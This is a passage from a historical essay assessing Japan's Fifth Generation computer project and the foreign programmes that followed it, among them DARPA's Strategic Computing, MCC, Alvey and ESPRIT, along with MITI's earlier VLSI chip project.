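Warren blamed some of these faults on how MITI had organised the work. He thought the ministry had forced basic research into a framework suited to industrial development, with phases, milestones and machines fixed in advance, and that this had kept ICOT from changing direction. Haridi and Sundström similarly wrote that the field had clearly been moving from dedicated to general-purpose hardware since 1985, and that ICOT had not been flexible enough to follow. They suggested that ICOT could have helped to set standards for adding a little support for symbolic languages to ordinary processors. They also thought it was a mistake to fix the length of a research project at all.

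But ICOT planned each stage separately, and the second was just beginning in 1985. ICOT could still have switched to general-purpose processors at a moderate cost, so the formal schedule cannot fully explain why it didn't. Fuchi's group believed in the design, and the funding gave it little reason to reconsider.

Other observers admired the same persistence. Gallaire had kept to a single technology at ECRC and recommended this to anyone founding a new centre, since it lets researchers see one problem from several sides. Bibel listed the unchanged long-range goals among the project's strengths. The New York Times judged that Japan's ability to stay the course had turned from a strength into a liability, because the industry had moved elsewhere. Both views have some merit. Persistence suits a scientific question, which will still be there in ten years, but it is much riskier when the result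 is a machine that has to compete with others that improve every year.

Philip Treleaven defended the original choice of logic, arguing that there was no alternative in 1982 because neural networks, which learn from examples, were still a good seven years away. This is too strong, since the 1981 plan included other approaches. He also remarked that the plan for MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, was almost the same document with neural networks in place of logic. He meant this as praise for the original plan. But if the planners could replace the central technology and leave the rest nearly unchanged, the plan cannot have depended much on an analysis of what that technology could do.

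### Scientific influence

The project greatly influenced logic programming. Warren wrote that it had given the field a tremendous boost, and he called guarded Horn clauses (GHC), the core of KL1, the most elegant language of its type. His group had used ideas from GHC in Andorra-I, which is good evidence of influence because he thought ICOT had been wrong to rely on such languages for everything. Ross Overbeek of Argonne pointed out in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that Japan's large financial commitment to logic programming had itself led computer scientists elsewhere to take the subject more seriously and start sizable projects of their own.

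Several evaluators also thought the project had changed how foreign researchers regarded Japan. According to Bibel, Western scientists had rarely taken their Japanese colleagues seriously before, and now treated them as equals. Stevens asked whether the project had given Japan new visibility in world computer science and answered "absolutely yes", by far his most confident answer. Improving Japan's standing had been one of the planners' aims in 1981, so this counts as a success on their own terms.

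The project had less influence outside the field. Gallaire looked for effects on artificial intelligence and software engineering, and found promising signs in legal reasoning and theorem proving but little else. Stevens thought knowledge-based systems were unlikely to become a major alternative to the object-oriented methods that programmers were then adopting.

Warren proposed judging ICOT against similar institutions, and considered its achievements comparable to those of ECRC, SICS and MCC, an American research consortium in Texas. That is a reasonable standard for the quality of research, and Stickel reached much the same conclusion about ICOT's work on logic programming. But SICS and ECRC had research directions very similar to ICOT's, so all of these institutes could have done excellent work on an approach that was a dead end. Warren also did not compare costs. Bibel, Warren and Stickel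 relied on their own knowledge of the field and did not count citations or users. Specialists in logic programming could see what the project had done for their subject, but were less likely to notice if the rest of computer science was ignoring it.

### Trained people

Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, who had worked at ICOT for a year, thought most foreign evaluators had missed its subtler successes. In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), he argued that ICOT had trained a generation of computer scientists. It brought together engineers from rival companies, put them in touch with university professors, and gave them email and a reason to publish abroad, none of which was normal in Japanese corporate laboratories in the early 1980s. An unusually high proportion of the researchers earned doctorates, and several became professors. Several also changed companies or moved from companies to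 universities, although large Japanese firms expected to employ people for life. Tick thought this had surprised some of the companies.

He called these opinions "unsubstantiated", but others had the same impression. Haridi and Sundström wrote that many young engineers had learned skills they could not have acquired without ICOT. They singled out the design of machines in which groups of processors share memory and keep their local copies of the data consistent, because successful commercial parallel computers were moving in that direction. Gallaire expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on ICOT's people once they began to build parallel systems. Executives in Tokyo also mentioned the training to the New York Times, which put the number of engineers trained at "hundreds, perhaps thousands".

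A figure in the hundreds of people is plausible, given the size of the project's staff in 1991 and the turnover at ICOT. Because the teams were smaller in the early years, a figure in the thousands would be surprising unless it included everyone who attended a committee or working group.

The value of the training is harder to judge. The companies would have employed most of these engineers anyway, and the engineers would have learned something else. Tick himself noted that the manufacturers could presumably have learned processor design from a more conventional machine. He also attributed the decline of lifetime employment to wider forces, and asked whether Japan needed a national project of this size to create such networks in every generation. Stickel hoped the researchers would spread logic programming in their companies but thought the barriers were high, since industry had ignored Lisp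 for years.

Training also conflicted with research. Haridi and Sundström pointed out that science benefits when experienced people stay, while their companies benefit when they return with their knowledge. ICOT compromised by keeping most of its key people and letting others return. Warren considered the turnover a handicap, and understood that ICOT could not choose most of its staff. ECRC, MCC and SICS had neither problem.

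### Commercial use

The project's friends and critics agreed that its technology had found little commercial use. Gallaire had never believed in the grand plan of 1981, but he had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology by 1992. He found few real applications and no direct effect on the computer makers' products. The lack of effect on products disappointed him more, because the makers had supplied the project's researchers and built its machines. He wondered whether ICOT had done enough to win their support but could not tell from a distance.

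MITI wanted official foreign partners for any continuation of the project. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry would support research only if industry paid half, and Warren doubted in his report that any British company would be interested while the software ran only on ICOT's own machines. Even if ICOT moved the software to standard computers, he thought the benefits were too distant for most British companies.

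Bibel replied that basic research needs many more years to show economic effects, and that these might be enormous. Nothing in the next few years supported his forecast, and during that time MITI's own committee gave up hope of early products.

An American panel studied the use of artificial intelligence in Japan by visiting companies. The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), based at a college in Maryland, organised the panel with money from the US National Science Foundation and the US defence research agency. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, chaired it. Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1994) explain in *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* that the panel visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and sent its draft report to the host organisations for review before publishing it in May 1993. The panel had less at stake in ICOT's survival than the workshop's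 guests did, though the hosts' comments may have softened the report.

The book edition, *Advanced Software Applications in Japan*, gives the panel's conclusions about ICOT's research separately from those about expert systems in business. Expert systems are programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to tasks such as diagnosis, planning and design. Feigenbaum summarised the findings in a talk that Stanford University News Service reported in *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* He said the United States still led in the quality and quantity of basic research on expert systems. The two countries did about the same amount of applied research, but Japan's was better. Japanese applications had caught up with American ones in quality and, relative to the size of the economy, in number, although Japan's smaller economy meant it had fewer in total. The number of applications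 was growing faster in Japan.

Feigenbaum's main example was Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses. The company learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority stake in a small artificial intelligence firm, and invested about $3.5 million in using the technology to make its manufacturing more efficient. It estimated it was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum attributed Japan's progress partly to large computer makers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, which sold software for expert systems and helped customers use it. In the United States, the large makers offered little, and most support came from small software companies.

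These findings are awkward for the Fifth Generation project. Its planners had promised expert systems as one of the main uses, and by 1992 Japanese companies were using them profitably, but Stanford's account credits the companies and does not mention ICOT. The area where Japan still trailed was basic research, which was ICOT's job, although ICOT was only one of many Japanese laboratories and had worked mostly on machines and languages. The project's publicity may have encouraged firms such as Sekisui Heim to try artificial intelligence, and some of its engineers may have worked on such systems later, but companies' estimates of their savings would not show either effect.

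### The charge of failure

The New York Times judged the project by its goals and by what industry wanted. It put the cost at 400 million dollars, which was about right. The headline called the project "Japan's Lost Generation". Washington was debating whether to help American companies compete, and the story presented the project as proof that even MITI could misjudge which technologies would matter. That is a reasonable conclusion about MITI's foresight. But a reporter looking for products had little reason to ask what the project had done for the theory of parallel languages, and the story mentioned the benefits of training only near the end.

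The story also presented MITI's decision to give away the software as a sign of how far the project had fallen since it frightened the United States. Shapiro disagreed. Participants at the workshop received a collection of reports by past visitors to ICOT, including one he had written in 1982 and forgotten. In it he had said that the project intended to make its results available to the international community. Giving the software away was consistent with that intention, although MITI would presumably have found it harder to do if Japanese companies had wanted to sell the software.

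J. Marshall Unger, a specialist in East Asian writing systems, had criticized the project on different grounds years before its results were in. In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, Unger (1987) argued that it was an illusion to expect that enough computing power would overcome the handicaps of writing Japanese with thousands of characters. He also rejected the idea that the project would produce machines that untrained people could use. The final results do not settle the argument about writing, because ICOT never built a machine that took dictation, which would have been a fair test. Unger was right about untrained users, since the project's main product was a parallel machine that even professional programmers had to learn a new language to use.

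The historian Colin Garvey questions the standard used to judge the project. In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019), he describes it as the first large national artificial intelligence programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open and international, aimed at public goods, and planned no commercial products. On Garvey's account, many American computer experts still presented it as an economic threat, and people later remembered it as a failure. He links this to a wider shift in the United States from state-funded science to private, profit-seeking research. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), he had complained that insiders have written most of the history of artificial intelligence, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

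Bibel had said part of this in 1992. He wrote that some people had overreacted in 1981 by talking of a technological war, and were now overreacting again by calling the project a failure because their fears had not come true. The planners' promises of 1981 also support Garvey's view.

People outside the United States also expected practical results. The planners had even set a price for their translation system. Gallaire, who admired the project, was disappointed to find so little use of it. Shapiro wrote that everyone who believed in its direction had hoped to see commercial applications "well on their way" by the end. Garvey is right that the project never promised to put products on the market by 1992, but it did promise technology that people would eventually want to use, and even its supporters thought it fell short of that.

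## Whether Japan's announcement set off a race

Japan's project planned no products, but people abroad could still fear the products that might follow. Edward Feigenbaum, who later led the panel that visited Japanese companies, was the most prominent American to raise the alarm. The Japanese planners had consulted him, and he praised the project in an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference of 1981. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

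### The alarm and its critics

In 1983 Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published the warning as a book, *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that wealth would come to depend more on knowledge than on raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, they wrote, so it had to dominate the computer industry and build a new industry that sold knowledge, which would make it the world's leading industrial power. They warned that America would end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in reply and called it essential to national defence. They cited a recent air battle in which Israel had shot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing one, and predicted that computers would take over from people in managing such battles.

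Most of this explains why Japan would want to lead in computing, but little of it addresses whether ICOT, with some 40 engineers, could build the machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made two forecasts about that in Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), and both looked right nine years later. He expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel computers for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted it would achieve the larger aim, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He didn't think the subject suited engineers on loan from computer companies for three years.

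McCarthy also noticed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur their colleagues and governments, as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He opposed a single government plan for American industry because the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted. He recalled that in 1960 the government had turned down the approach on which later integrated circuits were based. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money.

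Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a much angrier review for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of artificial intelligence, had announced in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, which by that standard left the Japanese little to do. He thought full success was very unlikely if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected ICOT to build some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

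Weizenbaum's main objection was moral. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that there were compelling reasons for an American project besides defence, but he found only military reasons in the pages that followed. He wanted students to know that their work in artificial intelligence would probably end up in weapons. In December the magazine printed a reply from Feigenbaum and McCorduck and a rejoinder from Weizenbaum. They argued about jokes and missing citations. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said that a robot companion for old people, which had horrified Weizenbaum, was obviously a joke. Nobody in the exchange discussed whether Japan was likely to succeed.

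Feigenbaum also stood to gain financially if Washington believed his forecast, though that does not make it wrong. He had co-founded IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which sold artificial intelligence software and later won contracts from the American programme. His book did not start that programme, because the first written proposal for it dates from September 1982, before the book was published.

### Kahn's pyramid

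The proposal came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research that might be useful to the American armed forces. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of what followed. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never gained complete access to its records. But they interviewed most of the main participants and found many of the papers in former employees' attics and garages.

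Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for it well before he heard about Japan's plans. He made a growing budget one of his conditions for taking the job in 1979, and by 1982 the office had 82 million dollars a year. He believed that chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence were all close to major advances. In autumn 1981 he suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Japan's announcement came that same autumn, by coincidence, and gave him another argument.

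In his September 1982 proposal, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified the amount by citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose artificial intelligence. The Japanese had overtaken American memory-chip makers within a decade, and he warned that artificial intelligence was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Kahn's proposal is the best documentary evidence that Japan affected American plans.

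Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. In the later versions, the bottom layer held the networks, equipment and chip-making services that all researchers needed. Above it came microelectronics, then computer architecture, then artificial intelligence. Better chips would allow faster parallel computers, which would run programs that could see, understand speech and reason. Useful machines would follow at the top, but Kahn did not think anyone could predict what they would be or when they would arrive. He compared research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they explored it.

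Cooper liked the idea but did not think Congress would fund it in that form. Members and aides he had consulted told him that a request for 600 or 700 million dollars needed a clear benefit, so he wanted specific weapons and a timetable. Kahn's next draft, of May 1983, offered both, and it replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main foreign threat. Yet its target for logic programming machines matched Japan's almost exactly. Their speed was to rise from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990, and 100 million was the lower end of the range that the Japanese planners had announced. Gaines thought that Western research had quickly shifted to match the Japanese programme, and this target looks like an example. But logic machines were only one of 11 lines of work on architecture in the draft, and none of the parallel computers that DARPA later backed most heavily was a logic machine.

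In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had the plan rewritten by Lynn Conway, a specialist in chip design who had just joined the agency. The version that DARPA issued in October was built around one application for each of the armed services:

- for the army, a driverless vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back
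- for the air force, a "pilot's associate" to help with everything from navigation to tactics
- for the navy, a battle management system to assess enemy forces and suggest plans of attack

The applications were now supposed to drive the technology, whereas Kahn had wanted advances in the technology to lead to applications. The vehicle alone needed an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied between 50 and 100 a second. The engineers therefore had to start designing the vehicle before the components it depended on existed, and guess whether those components would arrive. Conway kept both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable in the plan but did not explain how the two fitted together.

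### Selling the programme

Congress was more worried about Japan than DARPA was. Feigenbaum testified before a House committee and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. DARPA had asked for 50 million dollars to start the programme, and Battista advised it to spend much more.

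Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan to look at the project. Roland and Shiman report that the two men came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computing and following the wrong path, but still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Congress approved the programme, and President Ronald Reagan signed the law that funded it on 8 December 1983.

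Cooper's confession calls for some caution because he made it years later, when it was easy to say that ICOT had never been dangerous. Garvey complains that many Americans rewrote history this way after the project ended. Some evidence from the time supports Cooper's account, however. Battista would hardly have accused DARPA of indifference in April 1983 if Cooper had been visibly alarmed, and the plan of May 1983 pointed to the Soviet Union. Kahn's view is harder to judge, because he wrote about the Japanese threat in 1982 but did so in a request for money. At least one senior official, Cooper's Pentagon superior Richard DeLauer, seems to have been sincerely worried, since he took the Fifth Generation seriously enough to want an independent study of military computing.

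Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at a Xerox laboratory, opposed Strategic Computing, fearing that the driverless scout would turn into a robot tank. Its members also suspected that the programme was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. The names were similar, and DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after Reagan announced the missile defence plan. But Cooper did not expect missile defence to work in his lifetime, and he was glad to hand DARPA's research on it to another office.

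### Cuts and retreat

DARPA had planned to spend 50 million dollars in the first year, 95 million in the second and 150 million a year after that. It spent 49.1 million in fiscal 1984 but only 68.2 million in 1985, largely because research on radiation-resistant chips had moved to the missile defence office.

The winter of 1985–86 was worse. Congress cut military research, and in December Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. He exempted missile defence, so the rest of the Pentagon's research had to absorb its share of the cuts. DARPA took 62 per cent of its cuts from the two offices that ran most of its computing research. The administration had asked for 142 million dollars for Strategic Computing in 1986, but DARPA ended up with 104 million it could use. Among other things, it bought fewer of the new parallel computers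 for researchers, who had less chance to write software for them. Carnegie Mellon University got one driverless vehicle instead of five.

Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left in 1985. The next head of computing research, Saul Amarel, had serious doubts about general-purpose artificial intelligence, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). A vision system built to steer a vehicle, for example, was no use in a factory. Amarel moved the programme towards narrower military tasks and spent much of his two years defending its budget.

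Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who succeeded him in 1987, went much further. He thought artificial intelligence was possible in principle but that the existing methods would never get there, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He was particularly hard on expert systems, and he ended the driverless vehicle project. His office's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics fell from 47 million dollars in 1987 to less than 31 million in 1989. Schwartz put what money he could into parallel computers, because they were already improving quickly and he thought DARPA's small budget would have the most effect there.

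A 1989 draft plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved machine intelligence from its own level in the pyramid into "software". DARPA never released the plan. The programme's annual reports stopped after 1988, and in March 1990 the agency's new director, Craig Fields, presented its budget to Congress without mentioning Strategic Computing by name. The work on parallel machines became the core of a larger federal programme in high performance computing, which aimed to solve difficult problems in science and engineering and had no particular need for machine intelligence.

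Like ICOT, DARPA kept the funding but gave up the goal that had justified it. It kept spending on the programme after dropping its name, and the total had reached just over 1 billion dollars when the accounts closed on 30 June 1993. Roughly 456 million of that was spent up to 1988, so more than half of the spending came after DARPA had stopped reporting on the programme in public.

### What Strategic Computing produced

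Parallel computing did best. The Connection Machine, built by a new company called Thinking Machines, linked about 65,000 very simple processors. Its second model, released in 1987, could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. By 1993 Thinking Machines and Intel, which DARPA had also supported, had about two-thirds of the commercial market for computers with very large numbers of processors.

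This was real use, but DARPA had helped create the demand. It had placed at least 16 of the second model with various organisations, although the navy and the missile defence office paid for some of them. Rival manufacturers accused DARPA of favouritism. In May 1993 the government's auditors found that DARPA had overemphasised hardware and that the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

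The results in artificial intelligence were uneven. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95 per cent accuracy. Salisbury, whose account closely follows Roland and Shiman's, counts speech recognition and the understanding of written language as the clearest successes, because both moved from the laboratory into military and commercial use. Vision programs improved on specific tasks but could not interpret a scene nearly as quickly or accurately as a person. The driverless vehicle passed its obstacle tests in 1987, shortly before Schwartz cancelled it.

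DARPA had wanted a general expert-system tool that would work in any field, but it never got one. Systems made for a single job could still be very useful. The navy's Pacific headquarters had one that tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what normally took the staff 15 hours, and the navy used it routinely. The pilot's associate gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988, after which DARPA ordered the air force to turn it into a finished product quickly, using existing computers. The final version of 1992 was officially "an unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who had worked on it, considered it a failure, and no such system entered service in that decade.

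Japan and the United States both built more or less the parallel computers they had planned, but neither got the general intelligence that was supposed to run on them. That might have reassured anyone who had feared a Japanese victory. The Americans had chosen different machines and languages, so ICOT's commitment to logic programming cannot be the whole reason for its disappointments, and some of the problems were too hard for anyone at the time.

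### Replies from industry and Europe

American companies reacted sooner than their government. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was so alarmed by the Japanese plan that he wrote to the heads of the computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They agreed to form a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983. Members paid to join and then financed the research programmes that interested them. These covered software, computer architecture, computer-aided design and chip packaging. The companies that financed a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years.

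MCC was a commercial response to a state programme, and many of its founders did not want government money because of the interference that came with it. Congress instead helped by reducing the risk that companies doing joint research would face ruinous damages under competition law. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the Justice Department had only recently ended its antitrust cases against them. Members invested about 300 million dollars over eight years, but many of the original companies left and were replaced by others, which suggests that quite a few did not think the results were worth the fees.

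Britain's response was directly linked to Japan's project. After British delegates returned from the Tokyo conference, the government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, and in 1983 it approved the Alvey Programme, which Garvey says had a budget of 500 million dollars. The programme funded joint research by companies and universities on chips, software and knowledge-based systems. It ended in the late 1980s without a successor of similar size.

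The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was the largest, at 1.5 billion dollars over five years. The Community approved a pilot phase in December 1982, ten months before DARPA issued its plan, which makes Garvey's claim that the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT doubtful. The American figures may still have helped when ministers agreed to the main programme in early 1984. ESPRIT also lasted the longest, and the Community renewed it several times in the following decade. Its purpose was to get companies from different European countries to work together, and unlike ICOT, it never depended on one type of machine.

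| Programme | Began | Total, million dollars | Average per year, million dollars | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982 | 417 over 11 years | 38 | MITI |
| MCC | 1983 | 300 over 8 years | 38 | member companies |
| Alvey | 1983 | 500 over 5 years | 100 | government and companies |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 | 1,000 over 10 years | 100 | DARPA |
| ESPRIT, main phase | 1984 | 1,500 over 5 years | 300 | European Community and companies |

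The first line uses the total that Ishikawa gives. The table exaggerates the differences somewhat, because the figures for Alvey and ESPRIT include the companies' share and the Japanese figure does not. Even so, each government programme that responded to the Japanese project was larger than it. Garvey complains that hardly anyone in the West judged these programmes as severely as they had judged ICOT. He quotes a participant at a conference on Strategic Computing who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

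### How much Japan caused

Donahue writes that the United States "followed suit" after Japan. Roland and Shiman more carefully list four things that came together: a belief among DARPA's researchers that several technologies were ready, Reagan's wish to spend more on defence, Japan's announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to ask what would have happened if one of them had been missing. That is sensible advice for a historian telling the story, but answering the question of race pressure requires some such guess, and the dates help in making it.

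American efforts were already under way when Japan announced its project in October 1981. Kahn had been rebuilding his budget for two years. In 1979 the Pentagon had started a six-year, 320-million-dollar programme to bring military chips up to commercial standards. In the summer of 1981 a panel of its scientific advisers listed 17 technologies that could greatly improve American weapons, and ranked machine intelligence and supercomputers in the top ten. DeLauer told Cooper early on that the new administration meant to double the defence budget within five years, so money was available, and one official had already worked out how he wanted to spend it.

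It seems very likely that DARPA would have increased its computing research in the mid-1980s even if MITI had never held its conference. The increase would probably have been smaller, and Kahn might have got it through his ordinary budget and promised less. Japan's announcement made it easier to ask for a separate, named programme and to present machine intelligence as something the United States could lose.

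Japan's effect on the size of the budget is harder to find. In 1982 Kahn cited Japan as the reason for the size of his request, but he wanted yearly spending to reach $225 million, and the plan DARPA finally issued stopped at $150 million. In 1983 DARPA asked for $50 million for the first year, a key congressional adviser told it to spend a good deal more because of Japan, and it spent $49 million. If fear of Japan had been driving the budget, it would probably have raised spending then. The fear seems to have made approval quick and nearly trouble-free.

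Japan did not determine the programme's purpose either. Cooper put the three military applications at its centre because Congress and the armed services wanted to see what they would get for their money. These applications did not resemble the translators and office machines in the Japanese plan. No one could prevent the cuts of 1985 and 1986 by pointing to Japan, although a group of senators did save the programme from a separate reduction.

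Garvey has a good explanation of why the threat was useful. Artificial intelligence researchers had made extravagant promises to DARPA in the 1960s, and the agency cut their funding in the 1970s when the results did not appear. After that, another promise would have done little to persuade it. A warning that someone else was about to succeed had the effect that promises once had, and it did not depend on the speaker's own record. This explanation fits Feigenbaum very well but Kahn less well, because DARPA already trusted Kahn and had been raising his budget for that reason.

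The case for Japanese influence is stronger for MCC and Alvey. There is no sign that either was being planned before the autumn of 1981, and the founders of both were responding to news of the Japanese project. But MCC's members were also worried about Japanese makers of chips and consumer electronics, who were already taking their customers. They might have formed a consortium without the Fifth Generation, as 40 American firms did in 1982 to fund university research on semiconductors.

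### An arms race or a single shock

Garvey calls what followed Japan's announcement the first arms race in artificial intelligence and a precedent for the current rivalry between the United States and China. The programmes ran for more than a decade, counting from the announcement to the end of Strategic Computing, but in an arms race each side also keeps responding to the other. If that had happened here, the budgets should reflect it.

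| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, million dollars | Fifth Generation, billion yen (average for the stage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 2.7 |
| 1985 | 68 | 5.5 |
| 1986 | 104 | 5.5 |
| 1987 | 102 | 5.5 |
| 1988 | 132 | 5.5 |
| 1990 | under 100 | 7.0 |

Japan's average spending doubled in 1985, and the following winter the Americans cut their programme well below its planned level. Japan spent most heavily between 1989 and 1991, when DARPA had stopped mentioning Strategic Computing and was cutting its artificial intelligence research. Nothing in Roland and Shiman's account suggests that anyone at DARPA proposed a change because of a machine ICOT had built. The important decisions resulted from the federal deficit, missile defence, and Schwartz's low opinion of expert systems.

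Japan did not speed up either. ICOT kept to its 1981 schedule and then added a year. While the Americans, the British and the Europeans were announcing programmes, MITI was spending less than it had first hoped, and the later increases went mostly on larger machines that were in the plan from the start. MITI's officials quite possibly cited Strategic Computing or ESPRIT when they argued with the Ministry of Finance, and so protected the project from cuts. Even so, the foreign programmes would only have helped Japan carry on as planned.

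ICOT was also unusually open for a participant in an arms race. Western governments could ask about its progress, and they seem to have become less worried as they learned more.

Garvey is more convincing about the first reaction. One conference in Tokyo helped bring about public and private programmes on two continents within three years, which together were many times the size of Japan's project. The people running these programmes also watched one another to some extent. But the evidence fits a single shock better than a race. Each country reacted to the announcement, and after that its programme depended mainly on its own politics and the progress of its research.

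American fear of Japanese computing lasted through the 1980s, but it was mostly about things other than the Fifth Generation project. In August 1983 the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy held a conference at Los Alamos about Japan's separate supercomputer project, which they thought could destroy the American manufacturers they relied on. Cooper told the meeting that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories and that DARPA would concentrate on artificial intelligence. DARPA later helped pay for a consortium of American chip makers because Japanese firms were taking over the market for memory chips. In 1987 the White House's science office warned that both Japan and Europe threatened the American lead in high performance computing. In these cases the Americans were responding to products that Japanese companies were selling or would soon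 be able to sell, and the pressure continued for as long as the products sold.

In January 1990, federal agencies seeking President George H. W. Bush's support for the high performance computing programme agreed not to argue that it would help the country compete. Several of his advisers disliked anything that resembled a government plan for industry, and the agencies thought they would do better to talk about what American scientists needed. The White House took another year to agree, then asked Congress for $638 million, almost five times what Strategic Computing had received in its best year.

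## Other state-directed computing programmes

The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes were both directed by the state, and both pursued goals that nobody knew how to reach. Both facts may help explain why the programmes gave up their original aims, but these two cases alone cannot show which mattered more. Other programmes help to separate the two explanations. MITI ran projects with more modest aims, other Japanese agencies built supercomputers for scientists who were waiting to use them, and the Soviet Union planned its entire computer industry from the centre.

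### A chip project aimed at IBM

MITI's most admired project, on very large-scale integration (VLSI), ran from 1976 to 1980. VLSI means putting a hundred thousand or more transistors on one chip. The project grew out of a leak in the spring of 1974, when, according to Tani's *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"), officials and computer makers received an anonymous document of 40 to 50 pages about IBM's plans. IBM apparently meant to develop a million-bit memory chip by 1980 and use it in its next computers. The information came from an antitrust case in which IBM had to explain its strategy. Japanese makers were then trailing the Americans on 4,000-bit chips.

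IBM cancelled its planned Future System computer in 1975, but people in Japan went on expecting it by 1980 at the latest. MITI and the companies were therefore under as much pressure as if IBM were still developing it.

Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed the joint laboratory. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) quotes a party leader who said Japan had too many computer makers "to cope with the monster, IBM". The companies wanted subsidies without the laboratory, and MITI doubted that a large joint effort would work. The companies gave in because they could not get the money otherwise. The project cost about 70 billion yen, or 288 million dollars, over four years. The government provided 30 billion yen of this as an interest-free loan and the companies paid the rest, whereas MITI later paid the whole research budget of the Fifth Generation project.

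Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. They argued for half a year about where to put the laboratory before housing it in a wing of NEC's research centre, and lent it about 100 researchers. Each company supplied the leader of one team, and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory supplied the leader of a sixth. Every team included people from several firms. The teams worked only on techniques and materials that all five companies needed, and half of them looked for ways to draw finer patterns on silicon. The companies did the more applied work in two separate groups, mostly at their own sites, and Sakakibara found little exchange of information in those groups.

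Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official who managed the project, saw his main task as getting hostile engineers to talk to one another, and he went drinking with them as often as he could. One participant called this "management by whisky". By 1980 the laboratory had three kinds of electron-beam equipment that could draw lines a micrometre wide or less, and the project as a whole had led to more than 1,000 patent applications. Of these, 16 per cent were for joint inventions by people at different companies. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the laboratory, thought this was a good deal of cooperation for competitors, though it also means that the firms could have made most of the inventions without a shared laboratory.

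American chip makers complained that the project was an unfair trade barrier and that its patents were closed to them. In January 1980 MITI responded by offering to license the patents to American companies.

### How much the chip project contributed

Japanese firms soon dominated the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) puts the Japanese share of world sales at about 25 per cent in 1978 and about 80 per cent in 1987. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* gives a peak of 90 per cent of production. Japanese makers had lagged with 4,000-bit and 16,000-bit chips but were first to market with 64,000-bit and 256,000-bit chips, so the timing fits the view that the project was responsible for their success.

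Other changes happened at the same time, however. The telephone corporation NTT had started its own VLSI project in 1975, and American firms were moving their investment from memory to more profitable chips. Negrine and colleagues also point to NTT's large orders, cheap long-term credit from banks allied with the chip makers, and the companies' manufacturing skill. They describe the contribution of government policy as contested and report that companies did not send their best people to joint projects. But Sakakibara writes that Tarui listed the engineers he wanted and asked the companies for them.

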